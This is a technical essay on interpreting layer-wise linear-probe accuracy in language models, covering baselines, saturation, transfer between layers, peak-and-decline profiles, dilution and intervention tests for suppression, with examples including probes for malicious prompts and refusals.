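*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) reports a flat curve of this kind for Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model. Leung's first probes separated sentences with positive adjectives from sentences with negative ones. Held-out accuracy was 100% from layer 0 through almost the whole model, dipping to between 96% and 98% in the deepest layers.

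Leung took two precautions, but neither prevented this. Leung used different adjectives in the training and test sets, but "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar vectors, so a probe that has learned from one can classify the other. Leung also trained probes on shuffled labels, and the real probes beat them by up to 73 percentage points. That comparison rules out a probe that merely memorises its training examples, but not one that relies on the meanings of individual words.

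Leung then changed the label so that no single word could determine it. Each new sentence used a positive or negative adjective, with or without "not", so "wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive while "terrible" and "not wonderful" counted as negative. This label is the exclusive-or of the adjective and the negation, which no weighted sum of word counts can compute.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
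|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adjective with negation | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The second curve starts at chance and rises over eight layers, so the model must have combined the two words. From layer 8 up, the two curves are almost identical. A profile described only from layer 8 up, like the self-assessment curve, therefore does not show which kind of label the probes have found.

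### Measuring how much the wording gives away

Most labels fall between these extremes and can be partly predicted from the words alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measured how much for probes that assign texts to one of ten emotions, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. A probe at layer 0 scored 54.5%, and the best probe, at layer 11, scored 63.6%. The best probe therefore beat guessing by about 54 percentage points, and the model's layers account for only about 9 of them.

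Layer 0 is a useful baseline only if the probe reads the words themselves. A probe on the fixed marker at the end of a prompt starts at chance even if the words reveal the label completely, so a low score at layer 0 can mean little. In the multilingual study, accuracy rose by an average of 76 percentage points between layers 0 and 1, although the language of a text is obvious from its words.

A bag-of-words classifier avoids this problem. It uses only word counts from the text, often with extra weight for rare words, and nothing from the model. In the emotion study it scored 54.6%, almost the same as the probe at layer 0. For some safety labels it is already so accurate that a probe can improve on it only slightly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that counts of words and word pairs gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on datasets of toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get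 around a model's safety training).

Comparing probes with a bag-of-words baseline is more informative when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what capabilities a user's request calls for. The probes scored 94.0% on the main test, against 83.3% for the bag of words. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored 60.5% and the bag of words 38.6%. The hidden states clearly contained something beyond vocabulary, but the probes' accuracy fell by more than 30 points, which suggests that they had relied on vocabulary too.

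Researchers can also compare the trained model with copies whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained sentiment probes on BERT and on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Random copies can do well because each word still has its own vector, and the probe can learn which vectors go with which label.

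A variant keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them. *The Dead Salmons* applied it to Pythia-160M, a small language model, with probes that predict the latitude and longitude of a named place. The probes explained about 45% of the variation in location at layer 0 and still explained about 38% after the last randomised layer. Much as in the thought experiment, layers that had learned nothing carried most of the information through. The trained layers did only slightly better, although the difference was statistically clear by the top of the network.

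A model that lacks the behaviour can also serve as a baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict which prompts would derail a 70-billion-weight model into an unusual kind of response. Balanced accuracy, which counts both labels equally, was 0.63 at layer 0 and levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87 between layers 36 and 76. The same probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-weight Llama model that never responded this way, apparently because the derailing prompts were more ambiguous. The prompts' ambiguity alone does not explain the remaining margin of about 14 points. The paper accepts that part of this margin may arise because a larger model represents the same prompt in more detail.

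### Testing on new phrasing

All these baselines use the dataset's own examples. If every harmful prompt in a dataset has a similar style, a probe can also succeed by detecting the style. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training probes for malicious prompts on one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. It then evaluated them on held-out prompts from the same collections and on AdvBench, a separate set of malicious prompts.

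| Model | Test prompts | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Same collections | 94.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same collections | 97.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Same collections | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

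Probe accuracy on familiar prompts was close to 100% and nearly the same at every layer, but the probes missed more than half of the AdvBench prompts at every layer. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases was also over 95% accurate on most of the familiar combinations.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. Paraphrasing the prompts in a different style brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%.

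The models could recognise harm, identifying at least 96.5% of the malicious prompts when asked to classify them. The flat curve came from a real regularity in the hidden states, but that regularity was largely the style of the training prompts. High accuracy at every layer therefore does not establish that the model encodes the feature named by the label at every layer.

### Saturation in OLMo-2

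In a study of moral language, Reblitz-Richardson applied several of these controls to OLMo-2 1B and also looked for differences that a flat curve could hide. The study probed 37 versions of the model, saved every 1,000 steps from the start of pre-training to step 36,000. By step 4,000, the probes for sentences like "She betrayed the woman" had a mean accuracy of about 95% across all 16 layers. Accuracy barely changed over the remaining 32,000 steps, so the curve was flat across both layers and training steps.

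The words themselves explain much of this, since a bag-of-words classifier was 86% accurate on these sentences. Reblitz-Richardson compared them with three other datasets and found that the better the words predicted the label, the earlier the probes succeeded.

| Dataset | Bag-of-words accuracy | First step with mean probe accuracy of 70% | Mean probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
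| Positive and negative adjectives | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral sentences | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The compositional dataset contains 200 pairs of sentences in four groups. The two sentences in a pair describe the same action and usually differ by one mild word that changes its moral character:

- **Motive:** She lied to her parents to *protect* or to *humiliate* her younger brother.
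- **Target:** He gave the last loaf of bread to the *hungry* or the *wealthy* stranger.
- **Consequence:** He kept the secret to keep his sister *safe* or *hurt*.
- **Role:** The judge accepted the gift to free the *innocent* or the *guilty* prisoner.

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on three groups and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. In the fully pre-trained model, average accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for a bag of words. The probes scored 85.8% on the kinds of sentence they were trained on, so changing the construction lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

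Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. The transfer test is strong evidence that the probes did not memorise particular words, but Leung's result suggests a stricter baseline, a probe on the word vectors alone. That probe might also transfer, because the trained vectors for "safe" and "innocent" may be similar, whereas a bag-of-words classifier treats the two words as unrelated. Two details favour Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation. The group that includes "hungry" transferred with at least 80% accuracy, although "hungry" is not a generally positive word. During pre-training, the label also became easiest to decode in layers 8 to 10, which suggests that the lower layers had added something to the word vectors.

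### How much noise the probes tolerate

Once accuracy reaches the ceiling, it cannot show whether the two labels are barely separated or far apart. Reblitz-Richardson's second measure, fragility, is meant to distinguish these cases. It adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the hidden state and finds the lowest noise level at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%:

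$$\sigma^*_l = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy of the layer-}l\text{ probe on } h_l + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A low value of this critical noise means that the encoding is fragile. For a linear probe, fragility depends on how far each example is from the boundary where the probe changes its answer. If every example is on the correct side at a distance of 2, noise with $\sigma = 1$ pushes about 2% of them across. Noise with $\sigma = 10$ pushes about 42% across, which reduces accuracy to 58%.

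On this measure, later layers looked much more robust than early ones, and critical noise kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Reblitz-Richardson found that both patterns came mostly from the scale of the hidden states, whose root-mean-square size grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Multiplying every hidden state by eight also multiplies its distance to the boundary by eight, so the probe tolerates eight times as much noise even though the labels are no better separated relative to the size of the vectors.

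| Training step | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Mean | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 36,000 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 15.0 |

For the last column, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's hidden states to the same typical size and fitted new probes. The steep fall over training disappeared. The ratio between late and early layers, which had been almost 15 at step 10,000 and 7 at step 36,000, stayed near 2. Even this remaining difference may not reflect a more robust encoding, because the pattern of variation in the hidden states also differs from layer to layer.

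Fragility distinguished models with nearly equal accuracy in a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on three collections of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writings by Darwin as a non-moral comparison. Peak probe accuracy was 0.740 for the stories and 0.750 for the other two. The repeated statements produced the most fragile encoding, with a mean critical noise of 5.63, compared with 6.94 for Darwin and 7.38 for the stories.

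Scale affected this comparison too, because the model trained on repeated statements had hidden states about 10% smaller. In a new analysis with a finer measure and matched scales, that model still had the lowest critical noise, at 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. But matching the scales removed about two-thirds of the gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the story-trained model was 0.01 to 0.91. The evidence for a real difference is therefore weak, and Reblitz-Richardson has not yet repeated the fine-tuning with several random seeds.

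### Whether the encoding stays the same

Probe accuracy can also stay flat when a layer erases the original encoding of a label and writes a new one in a different direction. Suppose a hidden state holds a label $y$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, on its first coordinate. The next layer adds $-y$ to the first coordinate and $+y$ to the second. Probes fitted separately at each layer score 100% at both. A probe transferred from the lower layer reads a coordinate that is now always zero, so it does no better than chance.

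Researchers can detect such changes by training a probe at each layer and applying it unchanged to every other layer. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) did this for an eight-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. They used 243 probes, one for each combination of a digit with a row, column or box, to predict whether the digit was already there. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers, whereas probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers. The shared encoding therefore appeared at layer 4 and remained stable through layer 7.

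In a language model, the encoding of a feature can change across layers without any visible break in the accuracy profile. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used Gemma 3 27B's choices between pairs of tasks to estimate how strongly it prefers each task, then trained linear probes to predict these preference scores. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to about 0.83 around layers 29 to 32, then declined slightly. Preferences were decodable at almost every layer, but the encoding at layer 2 differed from the one at layer 40. Probes from the early layers pointed almost at right angles to those from the late layers, and they transferred poorly. Probes agreed well with one another only from about layer 26.

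The same study shows that refitted probes can succeed in many ways even within one layer. The researchers removed the direction that the layer-32 probe used and trained another probe on what was left. On familiar kinds of task, this probe and those trained after further removals predicted preferences almost as well as the original. On topics missing from the training data, performance collapsed after the first removal. The study attributes the extra directions to topic-specific patterns. A series of refitted probes could therefore use different patterns at different layers and still produce a smooth, high accuracy curve.

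Accuracy can mislead when a probe is transferred to new data. Kniazev and Fijalkow also applied probes trained on the starting grid to later stages of the same puzzle. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero, but AUROC stayed at 1.0 for the middle layers, which means those probes still ranked the cases perfectly. As the grid filled up, almost every digit was present almost everywhere, and the cut-off learned from a sparse grid no longer suited the scores. Hidden states can also shift between layers, so AUROC is a better measure than accuracy for transferred probes.

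Comparing the probes' weights is less reliable than testing their predictions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences* warns that two probes can have very different weights and still detect equivalent features, because many sets of weights give similar predictions on the hidden states that actually occur. A successful transfer also doesn't show that the layers built the feature, since every transferred probe works perfectly in the network whose layers add nothing.

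### What a flat curve can establish

The case for persistence is strong when probes clearly beat the baselines for wording and random weights, remain accurate on new phrasing, and transfer between layers. The model has then learned a linearly decodable signal that goes beyond the dataset's vocabulary and style and remains decodable in the same form in later layers. This establishes persistence across layers, but testing whether the feature persists through further training requires a comparison between models.

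A profile that meets these conditions will rarely be flat from layer 0. In Leung's negation curve, for example, accuracy rises from chance over the first eight layers, which shows that the model constructed something, and then plateaus, which shows that the result stayed decodable. A curve that is already at the ceiling at layer 0 can't show that the model constructed anything. Even a well-tested plateau doesn't show that later layers use the signal.

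## A peak followed by a decline and whether it shows suppression

The claim that a decline after a mid-network peak shows suppression by alignment training has four premises:

1. Probe accuracy really is lower in the later layers than at the peak.
2. The later hidden states therefore hold less of the feature, rather than holding it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.
3. A later component caused the loss by writing against the feature.
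4. Alignment training taught that component to do so.

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, reports declines of this kind in six models. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. One question was whether a patient who takes warfarin should treat a headache with aspirin or acetaminophen. Each model processed every question twice, once with each answer appended. Marín then trained a linear probe on each layer's hidden state at the answer to tell the correct runs from the incorrect ones.

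| Model | Peak accuracy | Standard deviation across folds | Depth of peak | Final accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 35% | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.09 | 47% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.08 | 45% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.79 | 0.05 | 21% | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 41% | 0.62 | 0.12 |

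A seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, stayed at 0.50 throughout, probably because its tokenizer splits some of the answers into several tokens.

### Picking the best of many layers

The drop in the last column cannot be negative, because the peak is the highest point on the curve. Six flat but noisy curves would also show six drops, so finding a drop in all six models is weaker evidence of a real decline than it looks.

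Suppose that a probe's true accuracy is 0.80 at all 32 layers of a model and that a researcher tests it on 200 examples. The measured accuracy at each layer then varies around 0.80 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200} \approx 0.028$$

If the errors at different layers were unrelated, the highest of the 32 values would average 0.86, about 2.07 standard deviations too high. The last layer would still average 0.80, so the profile would show a drop of 6 points even though nothing changes between layers. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and share test examples, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.75 between every pair of layers would halve the spurious drop to about 3 points.

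The same calculation for Marín's data, with 600 hidden states treated as independent examples, gives an average spurious drop of at most 0.04. The reported drops are all larger, so selection probably doesn't fully explain them. The drops aren't necessarily noise even though the standard deviations across folds are about as large, because a fold with hard questions would lower accuracy at both layers and leave the difference between them much the same.

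Selection mattered more in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026), which trained linear probes at every stage of six models that process electrical recordings from the brain. The study compared choosing the best stage by its score on the test data with choosing it by its score on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In 9 cases, an earlier stage beat the output stage when chosen on the test data but fell behind it when chosen on the validation data. An earlier stage kept a real advantage in 11 cases.

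A permutation test estimates how well the best layer would score by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probes at every layer, records the highest score and repeats the procedure many times. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses such a test for similarity scores between models and applies each shuffle to all layers at once. This keeps the errors at different layers correlated, as they are in the real data.

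Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, shuffled the labels 200 times on 45 pairs of true and false sentences, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of 29 layers had an AUROC of 0.938 with the real labels. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588, and the 95th percentile was 0.664. None of the 200 shuffles reached 0.938, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

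Chance can produce far higher scores in a smaller sample. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to recognise text that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised, such as the opening of a software licence. They paired each memorised text with a paraphrase that the model had not memorised, trained on all but one pair, tested on the remaining pair and repeated this for every pair. With seven pairs and shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the best accuracy across five layers was 0.929 (13 of 14 correct), so a best-layer accuracy of 0.90 would be within the range expected by chance.

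Part of that high figure comes from the scoring rule. Rupa and Andy count a probe that is wrong 80% of the time as 80% accurate, because anyone could reverse its answers. Under this rule, an uninformative probe averages 0.656 over seven folds and 0.572 over thirty, instead of 0.5, before any choice among layers. The threshold of 0.929 therefore applies only to their sample and scoring rule, and other studies need to compute their own.

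A permutation test of this kind shows whether the peak is better than guessing, but it doesn't test the decline, since both scores may be well above chance. To test the decline, a researcher can choose the peak layer on validation data, then compare its probe with the last layer's probe on the same test examples. Suppose that, out of 500 examples, only the peak layer's probe gets 45 right and only the last layer's probe gets another 20 right, so accuracy drops by 5 percentage points. If the two probes were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000, so the drop is probably real.

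### Information in a form that the probe cannot read

Even when a linear probe's accuracy really drops, the information may still be there. Suppose a hidden state holds a label $y$ on one coordinate and an unrelated value $c$ on another, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The next layer adds $yc - y$ to the first coordinate, which turns $y$ into the product $yc$, and leaves $c$ unchanged. A linear probe falls from 100% to chance, because $yc$ is positive half the time for either label. But multiplying the two coordinates still recovers the label, since $yc \times c = y$. This is the earlier exclusive-or example in reverse.

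Researchers can check for such a change by also fitting a non-linear probe at every layer. If the feature has only changed form, the non-linear probe should stay accurate after the peak while the linear probe declines. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, compares the two kinds of probe across 42 layers. For a label with three classes, the non-linear probe was consistently about 7 points more accurate across layers. This constant gap suggests that the non-linear probe is better in general and that the feature does not shift to a non-linear form at any particular depth.

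Jeon and colleagues ran a similar check at the output stage of their brain-signal models. A non-linear probe beat the linear one by more than three points in at most 1 of 18 cases, so a shift to a non-linear form rarely explained the loss. Such a negative result is not conclusive, because a more flexible probe needs more examples and might miss a complicated pattern in a small dataset.

A probe can also miss a signal that is still present because it overfits its training data. This may have happened to the late-layer probes in *The Alignment Veto*, which did worse than a constant guess. If there were no signal, a well-fitted probe would roughly match the constant guess, so a score below it points to overfitting.

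A probe's risk of overfitting can increase with depth. Researchers usually limit overfitting by penalising large weights. Hidden states tend to be larger in later layers, so a probe there can produce the same scores with smaller weights and incur a smaller penalty. Unless researchers first rescale the hidden states, the same penalty strength restricts late probes less than early ones.

### Dilution

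Even if no available probe can recover the lost accuracy, a layer may not have suppressed the feature. Later layers keep adding unrelated information to the residual stream, and some of it may vary along the direction the probe uses, which would lower accuracy by diluting the feature's signal.

Suppose that the scores along the probe's direction follow a normal distribution for each label, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between the two class means. If the labels are equally common and the cut-off lies halfway between the means, then

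$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At the peak, let the means be $2s$ apart and the standard deviation be $s$. Accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%.

In a model of dilution, later layers add independent variation with a variance of $3s^2$ along this direction. The total variance becomes $4s^2$, so the standard deviation doubles to $2s$. With the gap still at $2s$, accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.5)$, about 69%.

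A later layer could instead write against the feature after the same peak, subtracting $s/2$ from every positive example and adding $s/2$ to every negative one. The gap would halve to $s$ while the standard deviation stayed at $s$, so accuracy would again fall to $\Phi(0.5)$.

| | Gap between class means | Standard deviation | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak | $2s$ | $s$ | 84% | 0.92 |
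| After dilution | $2s$ | $2s$ | 69% | 0.76 |
| After an opposing write | $s$ | $s$ | 69% | 0.76 |

Accuracy and AUROC cannot distinguish the two cases because both depend only on the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$. Weckauff and colleagues report a slight late dip in AUROC for harmful behaviour, which is ambiguous in the same way. An opposing write can also leave accuracy unchanged. If the later layer subtracts half of the whole coordinate, including the noise, the gap and the standard deviation both halve and accuracy stays at 84%.

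These calculations follow a single direction, but a refitted probe can recover from dilution or an opposing write if the hidden state contains a better one. For example, if a clean copy of the feature lies along another coordinate, with means $2s$ apart and noise of $s$, the refitted probe can use that copy and score at least 84%. If the unrelated variation appears by itself on another coordinate, the probe can subtract it from the original coordinate. Dilution and opposing writes therefore lower a refitted probe's accuracy only where no such direction exists, or where the training set is too small for the probe to find it.

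A peak and decline can occur in a network that has not learned to suppress anything. Rupa and Andy ran their memorisation probes on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. They measured how much better the probes separated the supposedly memorised texts from paraphrases than they separated two sets of paraphrases from each other. This margin peaked at 0.33 after the first layer and fell to -0.04 after the sixth and last. Random weights can mix the signal with other variation, which may explain the decline.

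Jeon and colleagues found something similar in their own brain-signal model. On one task, an early stage scored 0.202 higher than the output, even when they chose the stage using validation data. An untrained copy of the model produced much the same curve. They attribute the gap to the model's architecture.

### Measuring the gap between class means

The gap itself distinguishes the two cases in the worked example. Fix a direction $v$ of length 1 and follow the gap along it from one layer to the next. Because each layer adds its update to the hidden state,

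$$\Delta_{l+1} = \Delta_l + \left(\overline{v \cdot u_l}^{\,+} - \overline{v \cdot u_l}^{\,-}\right)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average contributions of the update to positive and negative examples. If the bracket is negative, the layer has written against the feature along $v$. If it is zero while the standard deviation grows, the layer has diluted the feature. The direction has to stay the same on both sides of the equation, so a series of refitted probes cannot supply this measurement.

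When the gap along $v$ shrinks, the information may only be moving to another direction, in which case a refitted probe would stay just as accurate. Measuring the gap is therefore most informative when the refitted probe's accuracy also falls.

Vicidomini measured this gap separately for attention and feed-forward components in fourteen small models from six families. The data were 250 pairs of true and false statements, read at the closing full stop so that the token was the same in both. Vicidomini used the direction along which the paired hidden states differed most, rather than a trained probe. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention output separated true from false better than feed-forward output did. One layer later, the feed-forward component's contribution turned negative, meaning that it shifted the hidden state towards the false side.

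Dilution alone would not produce a negative contribution, so the feed-forward component in these models does write against the truth direction. Removing the part of the update that lay along that direction restored readability in 17 of 18 tests, which supports this conclusion. It remains unclear why the feed-forward component does this and whether alignment training is involved.

### Final layers and next-token prediction

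The output layer needs information about the next token, so much of what the model computed about earlier text may no longer be useful near the top of the network. The last layers could therefore overwrite or dilute a feature as a side effect of predicting tokens, even if nothing in training targeted that feature.

The best-controlled evidence comes from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained six-layer transformers from the same starting weights on the same text, but with three objectives: predicting the next token, recovering hidden or altered tokens using context on both sides, and translating English into German. They then estimated how much information each hidden state held about the token at its own position.

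In the next-token model, this information decreased from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token increased. In the fill-in model, it decreased and then returned in the top two layers, where the model had to reproduce the token. The translation model lost much less, presumably because knowing the exact word helps in translating it. The three models had the same architecture and data, so their training objectives must account for the different patterns.

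Voita and colleagues found a result closer to a probe curve with a peak when they studied grammatical tags, which describe how a word combines with the words to its left and right. For each occurrence of a word, they checked whether the occurrences with the most similar hidden states had the same tag. In the next-token model, information about the left-hand part of the tag increased over the lower layers and then declined, while information about the right-hand part, which concerns words still to come, increased.

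Their methods do not show whether the upper layers erased the old information or diluted it. They estimated information by sorting hidden states into 10,000 clusters. Clusters mostly follow the largest differences between hidden states, so a feature that survives along a minor direction can seem to disappear. The comparison of similar hidden states has the same weakness.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found the same overall shape on practical tasks. They used each layer's hidden states as a summary of the input text and tested them on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task some middle layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway up. This comparison favours the middle layers, because it picks the best of many and compares it with a single final layer. But the average over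 all 32 tasks, which is much less noisy than the result for a single task, also peaked in the middle.

To find the cause, Skean and colleagues compared five image models. In four of them, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. The fifth, AIM, is the only one of the five that predicts the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that this style of training causes the mid-depth peak. However, the five models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is less controlled than the one by Voita and colleagues. BERT also fits this conclusion poorly, because its middle layers beat its last layer even though it fills in hidden tokens rather than predicting the next one. A broader explanation would be that the last layers specialise in whatever token the model has to produce.

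If so, labels that closely match the next token should stay decodable through the last layer, while other labels should become harder to decode in later layers. The curves from Kazei fit this prediction. Probe accuracy peaked at the last layer for refusals, which nearly always start with the same word, but in the middle of the network for correct answers.

Marín's logit lens measurements also fit. The logit lens passes a middle layer's hidden state directly through the model's output layer to see which tokens it makes most probable. When the appended answer was wrong, the probability of the wrong token relative to the right one was highest at 85 to 100% of depth, well past the layers where probe accuracy peaked. At that depth, the wrong token was about 11.5 times as probable as the right one in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B.

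The late layers therefore still carried a strong signal about particular answers, even though the probes became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Both can be true because the answers differ from question to question. The output layer has a separate direction for every token, but a probe trained on all 300 questions has to use one direction for all of them.

Results for the separate subjects suggest the same thing. Probes trained and scored within one subject had near-perfect AUROC from the early middle layers onward. At the final layer, probes transferred between finance and medicine had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but those transferred to or from transport had only 0.52 to 0.74. The distinction may have survived in forms specific to each subject, but this interpretation holds only if the scores within each subject come from held-out questions.

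### The same decline in base models

If alignment training caused these declines, models without it should not show them. Voita and colleagues trained their models from scratch on next-token prediction or another single objective, with no alignment stage. Marín lists the six models by their base names, without the "chat" or "instruct" label that developers add after alignment training, so those drops of 0.07 to 0.12 also appear to come from base models.

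The feed-forward component also writes against the truth direction in models without alignment training. Vicidomini found this in all fourteen models studied, only two of which are instruct versions. The study also included the base versions of those two, and truth was easiest to read at the same layer before and after alignment training (layer 17 of 36 in Qwen2.5 3B and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B).

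Alignment training might still deepen a decline that began in pre-training, and testing this requires profiles from both the base and aligned models. If accuracy drops by 0.08 in the base model and 0.12 in the aligned one, alignment training can account for only the extra 0.04. Even that extra drop could be dilution, so the test also requires comparing the gap between class means in the two models.

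Attributing an unusual feature of a curve to alignment training requires a comparison with the base model. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) fitted probes to 16 language models, and in most of them accuracy peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and then fell. OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct peaked unusually early, and the paper suggests its post-training as a possible reason. But Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M peaked even earlier, which the paper attributes to its small size and hybrid architecture. Only a comparison with OLMo's own base version could show whether post-training moved its peak.

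Such a comparison also has to use the same input for both versions. Aligned models usually receive prompts in a chat format, with special markers around each turn, while base models receive plain text. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how feed-forward components contribute to refusals. In instruct models using their chat format, the contribution was strongly concentrated in the late layers. But when six pairs of base and instruct models received exactly the same tokens, the last quarter of the layers contributed a larger share in the instruct version for only two pairs, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For the other four, the late concentration in the main experiment may come more from the chat format than from a change that the weights produce on any input.

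## Suppression and override tested by intervention

Opposing writes are too common to count as evidence of suppression on their own. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. To show that a model suppresses a feature, a researcher needs three results:

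1. An earlier layer represents the feature.
2. An identified later component reduces the feature or its effect on the output.
3. Disabling that component restores the feature or its effect.

The third result requires an intervention, the simplest of which is ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. Researchers often ablate single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component (32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B). Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run, such as one with a different prompt, and measures how the output changes.

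Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. If a component's usual output is far from zero, removing it gives the later layers hidden states unlike any that occurred in training, and the model's output can change for that reason alone. If other layers compensate for the missing component, ablation changes little even though the component normally matters. Careful studies therefore ablate random components for comparison and check that the model still handles other inputs correctly.

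A model overrides a feature when its output goes against the feature even though a probe can still decode it. Suppression can cause this, but so can a stronger competing signal that leaves the feature unchanged.

### A silenced feature with a flat profile

A refitted probe can score 100% at every layer even if a later component has cancelled the feature's effect on the output. Suppose that $y$ is $+1$ for harmful requests and $-1$ for harmless ones, and that a middle layer holds $y$ on one coordinate and $2y$ on another. A later component then adds some multiple of $y$ to the second coordinate. The output layer reads only that coordinate, and the model refuses when its value is positive.

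| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Refitted probe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | $y$ | $2y$ | 100% | Would refuse harmful requests |
| After the component adds $-2y$ | $y$ | $0$ | 100% | Harmfulness has no effect |
| After the component adds $-3y$ | $y$ | $-y$ | 100% | Refuses harmless requests only |
| With the component disabled | $y$ | $2y$ | 100% | Refuses harmful requests |

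The second row shows suppression, and the third shows suppression strong enough to cause an override. In the third row, the probe would score 100% even without the first coordinate, because refitting reverses the sign of its weight on the second coordinate. Only the change in behaviour between the third and fourth rows shows what the component does.

The same ambiguity affects Tam's finding that party was decodable in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct even though the model's political replies were balanced. A later component might suppress the partisan signal, or the signal might never have been connected to the model's replies.

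### The logit lens

Because probes do not show what a model is about to say, researchers who look for suppression often use the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced it for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The lens, which Marín also used, applies the output layer directly to a middle layer's hidden state:

$$\text{scores}_l = W \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l)$$

$W$ holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer. When a question has two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, $a$'s score minus $b$'s is $(w_a - w_b) \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l)$. The logit lens is therefore a transferred probe whose weights come from the output layer and stay the same at every depth.

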